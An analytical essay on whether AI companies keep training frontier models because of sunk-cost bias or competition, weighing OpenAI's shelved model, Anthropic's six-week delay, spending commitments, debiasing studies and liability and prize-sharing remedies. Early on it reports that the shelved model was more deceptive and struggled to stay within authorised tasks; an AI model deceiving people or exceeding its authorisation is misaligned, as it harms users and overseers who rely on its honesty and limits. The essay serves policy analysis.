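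The true figure may have been large. According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Business customers could easily reject a system like that, so even a fairly biased company might have held it back.

OpenAI may also have lost less than the full cost of training, because it could have reused much of its work on the shelved model in a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Astra second among all models on 17 November.

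The decision is still moderate evidence against a strong sunk-cost bias at OpenAI, and it shows that the company was willing to let rivals gain several weeks on it. Releasing an untrustworthy model would have harmed both the public and OpenAI's reputation, so the decision doesn't show which of them the company was trying to protect.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in an essay on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. He added that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay. It was therefore a response to general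 evidence about the pace of AI, not to a specific warning.

The delay is a poor test of sunk-cost bias because the run had not started. Anthropic had chips and staff ready, but it had not yet paid for months of computation that it would have to write off, so even a company with the bias could have waited.

Option value explains the decision better. Anthropic stopped before an expensive step and gave a date and a condition for resuming. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. This plan is more precise than OpenAI's open-ended hold on its largest run. But Anthropic will judge its own progress, and being "satisfied" is not a measurable result. If it starts in January without saying what improved, the evidence for option value will look weaker.

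How much the delay mattered depends on the measure. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead modelled how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate.

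The two figures can both be right, because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay and its staff can improve existing models or prepare a better run. A six-week delay to the next model may therefore only slightly delay Anthropic in learning how to build more powerful ones.

The difference matters for judging how much commercial risk Anthropic accepted. If a rival has a 10 percent chance each month of taking the market, it has about a 14 percent chance during a six-week setback and less than a 1 percent chance during a setback of two and a half days. On the AI Futures Project's estimate, competition would have given Anthropic little reason to avoid the delay, so the delay is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a costly pause.

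A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested a less flattering possibility, that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and be moving on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. The company's training schedule from before the announcement could settle the matter, as could outside evaluators with access to it. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

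Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times it may have had little choice.

Even a real sacrifice can benefit the company that makes it. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Those companies then tend to take an interest in the same practice. If caution attracts scarce researchers, some of what Anthropic spends on it is an investment in its reputation. A short delay would then be in Anthropic's own interest, and would also benefit the public if rivals copied it.

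### What Anthropic will do alone

Amodei's essay also contains a more direct test of the effect of competition, because it proposes one rule for all companies and a weaker one if Anthropic acts alone. Under the rule, companies would have to wait before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests that the law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days, as an experiment.

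The company is therefore willing to do 16 to 23 percent as much alone as it would if its rivals had to follow the same rule. The competition explanation predicts such a gap. A developer held back only by attachment to past spending would have no reason to offer more when its rivals had to do the same.

The 14-day wait is also a larger concession than it sounds. Lifland estimates that keeping to it throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Both delays are much longer than the 2 or 3 days from postponing pretraining. The mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless finds the promise almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an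 hour in thick fog near the edge of a canyon.

The gap between the two waiting periods is moderate evidence for competition. It would be stronger if proposing the longer wait had disadvantaged Anthropic in any way. A company can look responsible by supporting a strict law that it doesn't expect to pass. If OpenAI also adopted a waiting period, Anthropic could show that it was sincere by extending its own.

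### The reasons people give

In early September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America could not pause because "the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters". Bessent based his argument on a forecast of what China would do, not on what America had already spent, and that forecast has to be close to certain to support so general a conclusion.

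Even if the forecast is right, it does not rule out every pause. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Less than two weeks after Bessent spoke, OpenAI paused for 11 days. If the lead is six months, a pause of that length at one company uses up at most about 6 percent of it. Bessent's argument is stronger against a year-long halt.

If fear of China were a government's only reason not to pause, it should become more willing to pause once it could verify that China had stopped too. Refusing even then would suggest another motive, such as the economic value of the industry. The administration has at least acted as if it can influence China's behaviour. Amodei's essay mentions that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but this is weak evidence because a hotline commits neither side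 to slow down.

The employees' petition, "Pacing the Frontier", makes a similar claim about companies: no lab can slow down alone. Its signers see their employers' decisions up close. However, according to Axios, Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the petition is not fully independent evidence about why OpenAI continues. A company that doesn't want to stop would find it convenient to believe that it can't stop alone. But the signers also asked for a framework that would restrict their own employers, which someone looking only for an excuse would have less reason to want.

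Some employees think competition is no excuse. In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced that he was leaving because both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Hubinger said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. If that estimate is roughly right, continuing could be profitable for Anthropic and still be terrible for everyone else. Whether Anthropic would reduce the danger by stopping depends on what its rivals would then do.

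Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic's position on those grounds. The commenter supposes, purely for illustration, that things have an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly and a 60 percent chance if somebody else does. On those figures, Anthropic makes matters worse by stopping if a rival is sure to go ahead. But if things are certain to go well when nobody builds it, stopping is safer whenever the rival is less than 50 percent likely to go ahead.

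Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", citing authoritarian states, the benefits of AI and his belief that AI can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer held that belief. This commitment would be useful if the company said which findings would change its mind. Otherwise, Anthropic could always treat the next failure as a problem that more work will solve.

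### Sincerity or regulatory capture

Altman and Amodei have both asked for rules that would apply to every leading developer. In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards while praising competition as a source of progress and choice. If these leaders mean what they say, competition explains much of why they continue, and common rules would change their behaviour.

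Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term means rules that serve an industry instead of the public, for example by imposing costs that only established companies can afford. Amodei had acknowledged in September that earlier calls for regulation had drawn this accusation.

Seeking regulatory capture is also a forward-looking motive. If Sacks is right, Anthropic is calculating its future profits correctly but misdescribing its reasons, and its past spending need not affect the decision.

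The details of a proposal can help tell the readings apart. A company seeking protection would probably want a federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. But in passages of Amodei's plan that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that states should be free to go further in most areas and that complying with the law should not protect a company from liability. These provisions would be expensive for Anthropic, so they count against the capture reading, but they don't refute it, because a large company can survive lawsuits that would ruin a small one.

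OpenAI has also said that federal rules should not entrench incumbents, and that it wants obligations to match a system's capabilities and risks. A threshold that exempted small developers would support that claim. So far the company has not specified its first threshold or the evidence a developer would need to pass it.

Lobbying is better evidence than essays because it shows which laws a company will spend money to prevent. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and critic of the industry, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. Those efforts are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's public support for stronger safeguards. OpenAI might have objected to the details of those bills or preferred a single national law, but neither reason would explain its lobbying if it also opposed a national audit requirement that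 bound its rivals equally.

Leaders' talk of competition could also rationalise sunk-cost bias. Those who can't bear to abandon their life's work might sincerely blame China or each other. A binding and verifiable agreement would expose this, because leaders who had asked for one would need a new reason to continue. Until one exists, their calls for common rules are only moderate evidence for competition over bias, because they have given up little by making them.

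### Commitments of $895 billion

Fortune reported in November that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate.

Only the spending that Anthropic could avoid or recover should affect its decision to continue. The total does not show how much the company could cancel or what other customers would pay for the capacity.

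Suppose, with invented terms, that Anthropic could cancel a fifth of the commitments without penalty and rent out the rest of the capacity for 60 cents on the dollar. Cancelling would save $179 billion and renting would bring in about $430 billion, so stopping would be worth about $609 billion. The other $286 billion would be lost either way.

If other developers stopped at the same time, the rental price would probably fall, and each company would recover less from its contracts. At 20 cents on the dollar, stopping would be worth only about $322 billion. A common halt would remove the fear of losing to a rival, but some companies might still resist it for financial reasons, even if they had been telling the truth about competition.

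Halting only training would waste much less. Anthropic could use the chips to run its existing models for paying customers, at least while demand exceeded supply. The commitments require the company to bring in a great deal of revenue, but not to train a more powerful model by any particular date. Anthropic may still believe that customers will leave unless its next model is better than its rivals' models.

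A newcomer who took over these contracts would face the same bills and probably keep developing models too. The commitments are therefore good evidence that continuing is in Anthropic's private interest, and they make sunk-cost bias harder to detect. The dates of the contracts would reveal more than their total, because commitments Anthropic signed before a warning limit its later choices, while those it signed afterwards show how it weighed the warning.

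Investors add further pressure. Axios reports that roughly 40 percent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI. The price shareholders paid for their shares should not influence a company's decisions, but their expectations affect how cheaply it can raise more money. A fall in the share price would also hurt executives and employees who own shares, which gives them a personal reason to continue.

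Investors do not seem to have reacted badly to Anthropic's delay. Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, after dipping below their initial price of $83 the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and the rise may have had other causes. But shareholders who expected Anthropic to lose its lead because of the delay should have been selling. The rise is consistent with the estimate that the delay will set the company back by only a few days, but it does not show how investors would react to a year-long pause.

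### Abandoned projects elsewhere

Few companies build AI systems as large as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so evidence about such companies comes from a handful of decisions. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) examines a wider range of AI projects that organisations abandoned, including chatbots, surveillance systems and hiring software.

Researchers began with 2,109 entries in a public database of AI incidents and controversies, and found 91 in which an organisation had abandoned a system. In 77 of these (85 percent), the system had already been deployed. Ethical concerns contributed to the decision in 81 cases, most often concerns about discrimination or about privacy and security. Public criticism and other outside feedback contributed in about half of the cases, and a shortage of money or other resources in only 4.

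These organisations had already paid to build the systems they withdrew, so past spending did not make stopping impossible. Many of them stopped once the public was watching, which suggests that reputation also matters. But both findings depend heavily on the choice of database, which relies on public reports, mostly about deployed systems that have caused an outcry. An organisation that quietly dropped a project for lack of money would seldom appear in it. The 91 cases are therefore weak evidence that reputation matters, and they can't show how often developers stop after a warning.

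Organisations don't always give their real reasons for stopping or continuing. Stanford University withdrew a language model called Alpaca after critics complained that it produced misinformation, but the university's public statement mentioned only the cost of running it.

Many apparent shutdowns were also temporary. Chappidi and Singh left out several systems that their owners had changed or brought back. Uber, for instance, suspended its vehicles in Tempe, Arizona, but then continued operating in Pittsburgh.

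They also surveyed practitioners to learn about projects that never reached the public. The 28 respondents whose answers they used described 12 abandoned projects and 5 that had gone ahead although the respondent thought they should have stopped. Across these 17 cases, 14 respondents cited problems in development, such as poor data or weak performance, 9 cited limited resources, and only 3 cited ethics. One organisation gave up building its own language model at the evaluation stage, partly because buying one was cheaper or easier. It had already paid for much of the work, so it seems to have followed the forward-looking rule.

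The survey is too small to show how common any of this is. Chappidi and Singh recruited volunteers through professional networks and heard only one person's account of each project. They also did not record the projects' costs, so the answers cannot show whether organisations found the most expensive ones hardest to stop.

The five projects that went ahead come closest to a developer ignoring a warning, but none of the respondents cited an ethical concern about them. They pointed to development problems, limited resources, feedback from others or, in one case, the organisation itself. Four respondents thought the project should have stopped during development, when sunk-cost bias, a client's wishes or optimism could each have kept it going. The fifth project was a system for extracting details from leases. The respondent had warned that its output might include made-up details, but the client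 wanted a solution that used AI. That respondent thought the project should have ended before development began, when little had been spent, so the client's demand explains the decision to continue much better than sunk-cost bias does.

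## Which interventions work against which cause

A remedy works only if it changes something the decision depends on. Replacing a chief executive removes that person's attachment to past spending but doesn't change what the company's rivals do. A treaty with those rivals can change their behavior, but it leaves the executive's attachment in place. Most of the experimental evidence concerns remedies for bias. Support for remedies aimed at competition comes mainly from models, and nobody has tested those remedies on AI developers.

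### Targets, successors and reviews

*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways of making people respond to bad news about a losing project. The three that worked best were making failure less threatening, setting a minimum target that would force a change of policy if missed, and judging people by how they decided instead of by the result.

Other researchers later tested accountability in two experiments, using materials close to the originals. They found no effect of either kind of accountability, even after they strengthened the manipulation and enlarged the sample. This is a reason to be cautious about the finding on minimum targets, though it doesn't overturn it.

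A minimum target should help against sunk-cost bias because managers set it before they have spent much. A manager with a κ of 0.1 feels ten cents of discomfort for each dollar abandoned. That manager would feel a discomfort of 8 at giving up a project that has cost 80, but only 0.2 at giving up one that has cost 2. A target set when spending is that low is close to what an unbiased manager would set. However, the company can usually change it later.

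Another remedy is to give the decision to somebody who did not start the project. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Barton, Duchon and Dunegan, 1989) tested this with 123 employees of an engineering firm, all with managerial experience. Participants imagined running a division that had spent $60,000 of a $100,000 budget trying to win a sale that now seemed likely to go to a competitor. They could stop, or spend the remaining $40,000 for a 20 percent chance of recovering the full $100,000.

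Half the participants read that they had approved the budget themselves, and the rest read that a predecessor had. The scenario also described the original decision as either good or poor judgement. The table shows how many chose to continue.

| Who approved the budget | Described as good judgement | Described as poor judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 21 of 31 | 9 of 29 |
| A predecessor | 11 of 28 | 15 of 30 |

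Overall, 30 of the 60 participants who had approved the budget continued, compared with 26 of the 58 newcomers, so changing the manager made little difference. The description of the original decision had a much larger effect, but only on the participants who had supposedly made it.

Newcomers had an advantage that these totals don't show. Barton and colleagues also asked participants for the lowest chance of success at which they would continue. The forward-looking answer is 40 percent, because continuing cost $40,000 and could return $100,000. The newcomers' averages were 41 and 40 percent. Participants who had approved the budget would accept 29 percent on average after reassurance, but wanted 49 percent after blame. However, the newcomers' individual answers varied widely, and nearly half of them had accepted a gamble with only a 20 percent chance of success.

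The result for reassurance conflicts with Simonson and Staw's finding that people abandon a project more readily when failure is less threatening. The wording may be responsible, because telling managers that they used good judgement could also suggest that the project is still sound. A board could avoid this by saying that the original decision was reasonable but that new evidence shows the project is now a bad one.

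Other evidence on successors is also inconclusive. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports mixed results from a 2022 test of whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2008), in *Preference-based escalation*, attribute the effect of responsibility to people's preferences, because the people who choose a project tend to be the ones who liked it best. If so, a successor with the same preferences may be just as reluctant to stop, and an AI company may change little by promoting a new chief executive from the team that built the model.

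### When managers avoid the remedy

The best field evidence on these measures, and on how people get round them, comes from a study of bank lending. *Banking on commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) found that closer monitoring and a change of decision-maker both reduced escalation in commercial lending. However, some lenders resisted downgrading risky borrowers because a downgrade would have triggered the intervention.

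Suppose the intervention saves the bank 5 on every bad loan that a lender reports, but the bank loses 8 on every bad loan that a lender conceals to avoid the intervention. The intervention then does more harm than good if lenders conceal more than 5/13 (about 38 percent) of their bad loans.

If a failed safety test automatically transferred an AI project to an outside panel, staff who wanted to keep the project could choose an easier test or interpret a borderline result generously. The panel should therefore take over on a fixed date, at a fixed level of spending, or after the project fails a test that outsiders run and judge.

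Banks can also rotate loan officers on a schedule. One multinational bank moves its officers every three years, whatever the state of their loans. An officer who knows a successor will soon assess the same borrowers has less to gain by hiding a bad loan.

The easiest remedy for bias is a review that includes only the remaining costs, the remaining benefits and the alternatives, as the Green Book requires. But the review can't make directors forget how much has already been spent, so a reviewer who never knew the amount might do better. General instructions to think harder may not help much. Simonson and Staw tested asking people to outline the advantages and disadvantages of each option, and this was not among the three most effective techniques.

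### An AI model as outside reviewer

A company can withhold information about past spending more easily from an AI model than from a director. It can also give the model the same review twice, changing only the amount already spent, and see whether the answer changes. This takes minutes, whereas Guenzel had to search decades of mergers for such a comparison.

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran Staw's investment experiment on o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. After bad results, the model put an average of $4.65 million of the new $20 million into a division it had chosen itself, and $5.18 million into one that a predecessor had chosen. People in the replication by Dhanda and colleagues put in $8.41 million and $6.99 million respectively. The model therefore withdrew more readily than people did and, unlike them, gave slightly less to the division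 it had chosen itself.

In a second test, the model advised a vice-president who wanted to put more money into the same division. When that division had done badly, the model supported the plan in none of 500 cases. When the division had done well, it supported reinvestment in only 28 of 500 cases and moving the money to the other division in 429. Because the model opposed nearly every reinvestment, its advice would not help a board tell a failing project from a sound one.

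The model behaved very differently when Barkett and colleagues asked it to play an executive who had championed a declining division for over twenty years. The executive had stock options tied to the division, an insecure job, a divorce under way and a child's tuition to pay. On average, the model gave that division 69 percent of a $50 million budget. Barkett and colleagues call this escalation of commitment, but an executive in that position might want to support the division even if the company had spent nothing on it. The test shows that a model can adopt the interests of the role it plays, so a company that wants an independent review should not ask the model to answer as its chief executive.

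Pairs of models also discussed the decision. When the two were equals, 249 of 251 pairs escalated, compared with 115 of 249 when one was in charge and the other advised. This suggests that a second AI reviewer would not necessarily correct the first. However, the published averages for the two groups are inconsistent with the published overall average, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

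*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model TypeSafe made for fast decisions, which returns a choice and a set of probabilities instead of text. The tests, run in autumn 2026, used an unattractive investment from Arkes and Blumer and an adapted version of it. Jev rejected the investment in all 2,000 responses, whether or not the company in the scenario had already spent money.

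Past spending still affected the probabilities. In the original scenario, the probability that Jev gave to investing rose from 1 percent to between 6 and 7 percent when the company had already invested. In the adapted version, it rose from 0 to about 9 percent. Such a shift can matter if software acts on the probabilities. For example, a system that referred every project with a probability of at least 5 percent to the board for further discussion would refer the projects with past spending and reject the others. Part of the shift may reflect how close the project was to completion.

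Jev had other weaknesses that matter more for a safety review. In an adapted task, it had to choose between a programme that eliminated one risk and another that reduced total harm by more. It chose the greater reduction in 99.6 percent of responses when the answers were in one order, but in 65.6 percent when the order was reversed. It also answered a famous probability question correctly every time and an adapted version wrongly every time. A model that does well on a well-known test of bias may therefore fail when the same problem appears in a company's own documents.

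Imperatrice and colleagues mention one earlier evaluation of language models that found little sensitivity to sunk costs and another in which the effect varied between models and conditions. A company would therefore need to test an AI reviewer on the kind of decision it will review, with the answers in different orders. On this evidence, an AI model is useful for checking whether past spending has influenced a recommendation, but a board should not let it make the decision. If the developer also built the reviewer, outsiders would want to check it too.

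### Making it safer to stop

If a manager continues a project to protect a career, the company has to change what the manager loses by stopping.

In the model of smart and dumb executives, continuing a bad project pays because the board sees only whether the project continues. Suppose the board could see the project's quality for itself. Smart executives choose bad projects 20 percent of the time and the others 50 percent, so the chance that an executive with a bad project is smart is

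0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.29

whether the executive stops or continues. The executive still loses standing for having chosen badly, but gains nothing by carrying on. Giving the board direct access to test results should therefore weaken this motive.

The board can go further by rewarding executives who stop a bad project promptly. Judging executives on the quality of their decisions fits this aim. The failed replications on accountability are weak evidence about whether this works, because the participants had no careers at stake. But to judge a decision, the board needs to know what the executive knew at the time, and it can learn that only from good records or independent tests.

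Bad news also has to reach the board. Staw and Ross argued in 1987 that managers filter it as it moves up an organisation, and recommended rewarding honest reports as much as successful results. If a warning must pass through four managers and each has an 80 percent chance of passing it on, it reaches the board only 41 percent of the time. A direct channel from safety staff to the board would avoid this filtering, provided that staff could use it without losing their jobs. Barton and colleagues did not test Staw and Ross's recommendation because that would have meant changing a whole organisation's information system.

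If the danger is to people outside the company, the board may hear the warning and still have no financial reason to act on it. Employees then need protection when they report to a regulator as well as when they report to the board.

### Making the winner pay

None of these measures would stop a company that is right to fear its rivals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes two that might, both meant to weaken the incentive to deploy first. One makes the developer that deploys first pay if its system is unsafe, and the other gives the loser part of the prize.

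The earlier winner-takes-all case assumed a deployment cost of 10, a possible loss of 100 for each developer and an 80 percent chance of safety. Under those assumptions, a developer does better by leading than by following once the prize exceeds 12.5, but the two developers together gain only if the prize exceeds 62.5.

Now suppose the leader alone must pay an extra K if its system is unsafe. Leading beats following only if the prize exceeds

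(10 + 0.2K) / 0.8

The trigger reaches 62.5 when the liability, K, is 200, twice the loss to each developer. Tan calls this the double liability rule. A smaller liability still helps, since a K of 50 doubles the trigger from 12.5 to 25. If people other than the two developers would also suffer, K has to include their losses.

Even with K at 200, a developer could enter the race at an expected loss. With a prize of 75, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower 20, so each would rather lead than follow. Deployment is no longer bad for everyone combined, because somebody else receives the liability payment, and counting that payment gives a total gain of 10.

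No company could pay for a global catastrophe, and there might be no court left to make it pay. Tan therefore suggests that developers deposit money before deployment, in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond, and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. The deposit could be much smaller than the formula implies, because a developer that deployed without a certificate would be sure to lose it, and a certain loss of 40 deters as much as a 20 percent chance of losing 200. But a developer with a certificate would not risk losing its deposit, so the certificate would have to be reliable.

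### Sharing the prize

The alternative is to make losing less costly. A windfall clause, an idea that Tan takes from O'Keefe and colleagues, commits the winner to share its gains. The follower's share at which the trigger reaches the level where the two developers gain together is

S* = (1 − p)D / (I + 2(1 − p)D) = 20/50 = 0.4

At that share, the trigger is 10/(0.2 × 0.8) = 62.5, as required. The leader's and follower's expected payoffs are also both zero at that prize, so three thresholds that were far apart now coincide.

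The required share depends on how much the leader still has to pay, which creates a problem the paper does not discuss. Suppose the developers agree on a share of 0.4 at the start and then spend the 10. The table compares this fixed share with a liability of 200 as the remaining cost falls.

| Cost still to be paid | The two gain together if the prize exceeds | Trigger with a 0.4 share | Trigger with a liability of 200 |
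|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 5 | 56.25 | 31.25 | 56.25 |
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Once the leader has paid its costs, the sharing agreement no longer gives it a reason to stop. Keeping 60 percent of any prize is better than receiving 40 percent, and the risk of catastrophe is the same either way. Only an equal split would remove the advantage of leading. Liability still works because it depends on whether the system is unsafe, not on how much the leader has spent.

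While deployment costs remain, an equal split might delay even a safe and valuable system, because each developer would prefer the other to pay. Tan accepts some delay as a buffer against error, reasoning that people can recover from a late start but not from a catastrophe.

The promise also has to be credible. A developer that sees only a 50% chance of the winner honouring the agreement will treat a promised share of 0.4 as 0.2, which lowers the trigger from 62.5 to about 21. Money is easier to share than military power, and a contract might be hard to enforce against a winner with a decisive advantage.

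The two measures can support each other. If the follower gets a quarter of the prize, the liability needed at the start falls from 200 to 75.

### Pauses that each side can check

A voluntary pause can work if it changes what each side expects the other to do. Tan doubts that such pauses would work, because they leave the prize and the harm from a catastrophe unchanged, but this reasoning depends on the assumption that somebody is certain to deploy.

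In the earlier example, with a prize of 30 and a catastrophic loss of 200, the developer would wait if it put the chance of its rival deploying below 0.4. If it put that chance at 0.6, inspectors who could detect and stop more than a third of attempts to cheat would lower the chance enough for the developer to wait.

Inspectors could monitor the chips used for training, and independent auditors could examine each developer's safety work. Liability also requires verification, because a developer can't forfeit a deposit for an unsafe deployment that nobody notices. Monitoring could prompt a lagging developer to rush at the last minute, so Tan recommends combining it with prize-sharing.

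A pause also has to include every serious competitor. Two companies that trust each other completely will still hurry if a third is close behind and has not agreed to pause.

A government can solve this problem within its borders by blocking dangerous training runs at all companies. It doesn't need to know why a company wants to continue, because the order applies to biased founders and worried competitors alike. But the government has to identify which runs are dangerous, and developers have better information about that than it does.

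### Amodei's proposed law

The legislation that Amodei proposed in November 2026 combines several of these remedies. It would require leading developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and allow evaluators to work inside their companies. It would also make the 60-to-90-day waiting period compulsory and let the government block risky training.

Outside testing and resident evaluators would mainly reduce private information, so they would help most when managers continue in order to hide a mistake. The power to block training would work regardless of why managers continue. The waiting period addresses competition, because a company falls less far behind by waiting if its domestic rivals must wait too.

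David Sacks objected that the plan would amount to regulatory capture. That depends partly on which developers it covered. A $5 million risk assessment would add 0.1 percent to the cost of a $5 billion training run but 10 percent to the cost of a $50 million run. Exempting smaller and less capable systems would answer much of the objection, though large companies could still influence the standards.

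Others may find the plan too weak, as Häggström found Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait. Tan's model gives a rough way to consider what a longer wait could do. It assumes that the chance of a safe system rises with the time t spent on safety research:

p = 1 − e^(−λt)

where λ (lambda) is the speed of learning. If 24 months of research gives an 80 percent chance of safety, another three months raises it to about 84 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls by almost a fifth, from 20 to about 16 percent. However, the prize at which leading beats following also falls slightly, from 12.5 to 12.0, because the leader is more likely to collect it. On these assumptions, a wait makes the race somewhat safer without making anyone less eager to win, and it helps only if companies spend the time on safety.

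A national law would also leave foreign rivals free to continue. A 90-day wait that delayed American companies by the full 90 days would use up a quarter to a half of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese models, and each much stronger model would require another wait. The loss would be smaller if other research continued during the wait. This objection is a reason to seek a matching commitment from China. It is weaker against outside testing, which need not delay training for long.

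### When the diagnosis is wrong

Choosing a remedy for the wrong cause can leave the decision unchanged. The earlier example had a prize of 30 and a catastrophic loss of 200. In this version, the company has already spent 80. Its founder has a κ of 0.25 and would experience a pause as the end of the project, which would feel like a further loss of 20. The table shows how continuing and waiting look to the founder and to a new chief executive with no attachment to past spending.

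| Who decides | Continue | Wait, with a 60 percent chance that the rival deploys | Wait under a verified pause, with a 10 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | −16 | −44 | −24 |
| New chief executive | −16 | −24 | −4 |

If the board replaces the founder but the race goes on, the new chief executive also continues, because −16 is better than −24. The company has lost the founder's knowledge and is no safer. Directors who still believe bias was the cause might blame the successor's judgement, although the successor weighed the situation correctly.

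If governments arrange a verified pause but leave the founder in charge, the founder still wants to continue, because continuing scores −16 and pausing scores −24. The founder's company would be the most likely to cheat or leave the agreement. If it did, its rivals might conclude that pauses do not work, even though the cause was the founder's attachment to the project. In this example, the company waits only if it has both a new chief executive and a verified pause.

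A stopping rule that the company can rewrite has a similar limitation. Suppose the embarrassment of breaking a published rule is as bad for a company as losing 2. In the opening example, where a warning cut the project's earnings to 22, stopping was better for the company by 3. A manager with a κ of 0.05 feels a discomfort of 4 at stopping, so continuing seems better by only 1. The embarrassment outweighs that, and this manager obeys the rule. In the race, the new chief executive gains 8 by continuing and would break the rule despite the embarrassment.

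A biased manager may agree that the rule was sensible, since it records what they thought before they became attached to the project. A company under pressure from a rival can argue that the rule was written for different circumstances, and may be right about its own interests. A rule the company can rewrite therefore protects better against mild bias than against competition. A strongly biased manager might break it too, so someone outside the company has to enforce the rule if it is to bind either that manager or a company under competitive pressure.

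### Before the money is spent

Regulators, boards and investors often have to act before they know whether a developer is continuing because of sunk-cost bias or for rational reasons. They have the best chance of stopping a dangerous project if they act early, because past spending strengthens both the bias toward finishing it and the rational case for doing so.

In an interview from about 1981 that Arkes and Blumer quote, an American nuclear executive said that nobody sensible would abandon a $2.5 billion construction project. The executive argued that the industry should therefore start more plants without letting the anti-nuclear movement know, because by the time protesters challenged the licence, "we'll have a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground".

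Arkes and Blumer call this reasoning irrational, but the plan could work even against unbiased regulators. Suppose a plant costs $2.5 billion to build and new safety evidence cuts its value to $1.5 billion. Starting construction would then lose $1 billion. But if $1.5 billion has already been spent, finishing takes another $1 billion and produces a plant worth $1.5 billion, a net gain of $500 million. Regulators who count only future costs and benefits would let it continue if the site had no better use. If they also disliked waste, they would be even less willing to stop it.

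The same arithmetic applies to the earlier example of a $100 million AI model, where the date of the safety test matters more than who is in charge. An unbiased firm would stop after the warning only if it had spent less than $55 million. The limit falls to $50 million with a κ of 0.1 and to $44 million with a κ of 0.25. All three firms would therefore stop if the test came after $40 million of spending, and none would stop if it came after $60 million.

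Early action also helps when competition is the cause. A developer that has not yet paid for a training run needs a larger prize to make leading worthwhile, and a smaller guaranteed share of the winnings can persuade it to hold back. Negotiators who wait until every company has a finished model will find it much harder to design a working agreement.

The executive's plan depended on secrecy, so an obvious countermeasure is to make developers announce large training runs and data centres before they commit the money. A regulator could then ask for a risk assessment while stopping was still cheap. When the danger falls mainly on outsiders, the regulator also needs the power to refuse permission, since the company may expect to profit whatever the result of the assessment.

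Early tests on smaller versions of a model could miss dangers that may appear only in the finished one. Developers can reduce this problem by dividing a project into stages, with an outside test before each large payment. They will still sometimes discover a danger after spending most of the money, and then only liability, a binding order or their own conscience may prevent a release.

Contracts can make it affordable for a developer to stop later in a project. Suppose a developer needs computing power that costs 12 and would have no use for it outside the project. For an extra 1, the provider offers a right to cancel for a fee of 3, which would save 9 if the project stopped. The right is worth buying if the developer sees more than a one-in-nine chance that it will want to stop. A developer confident that the tests will go well would turn it down, so a regulator might have to require it.
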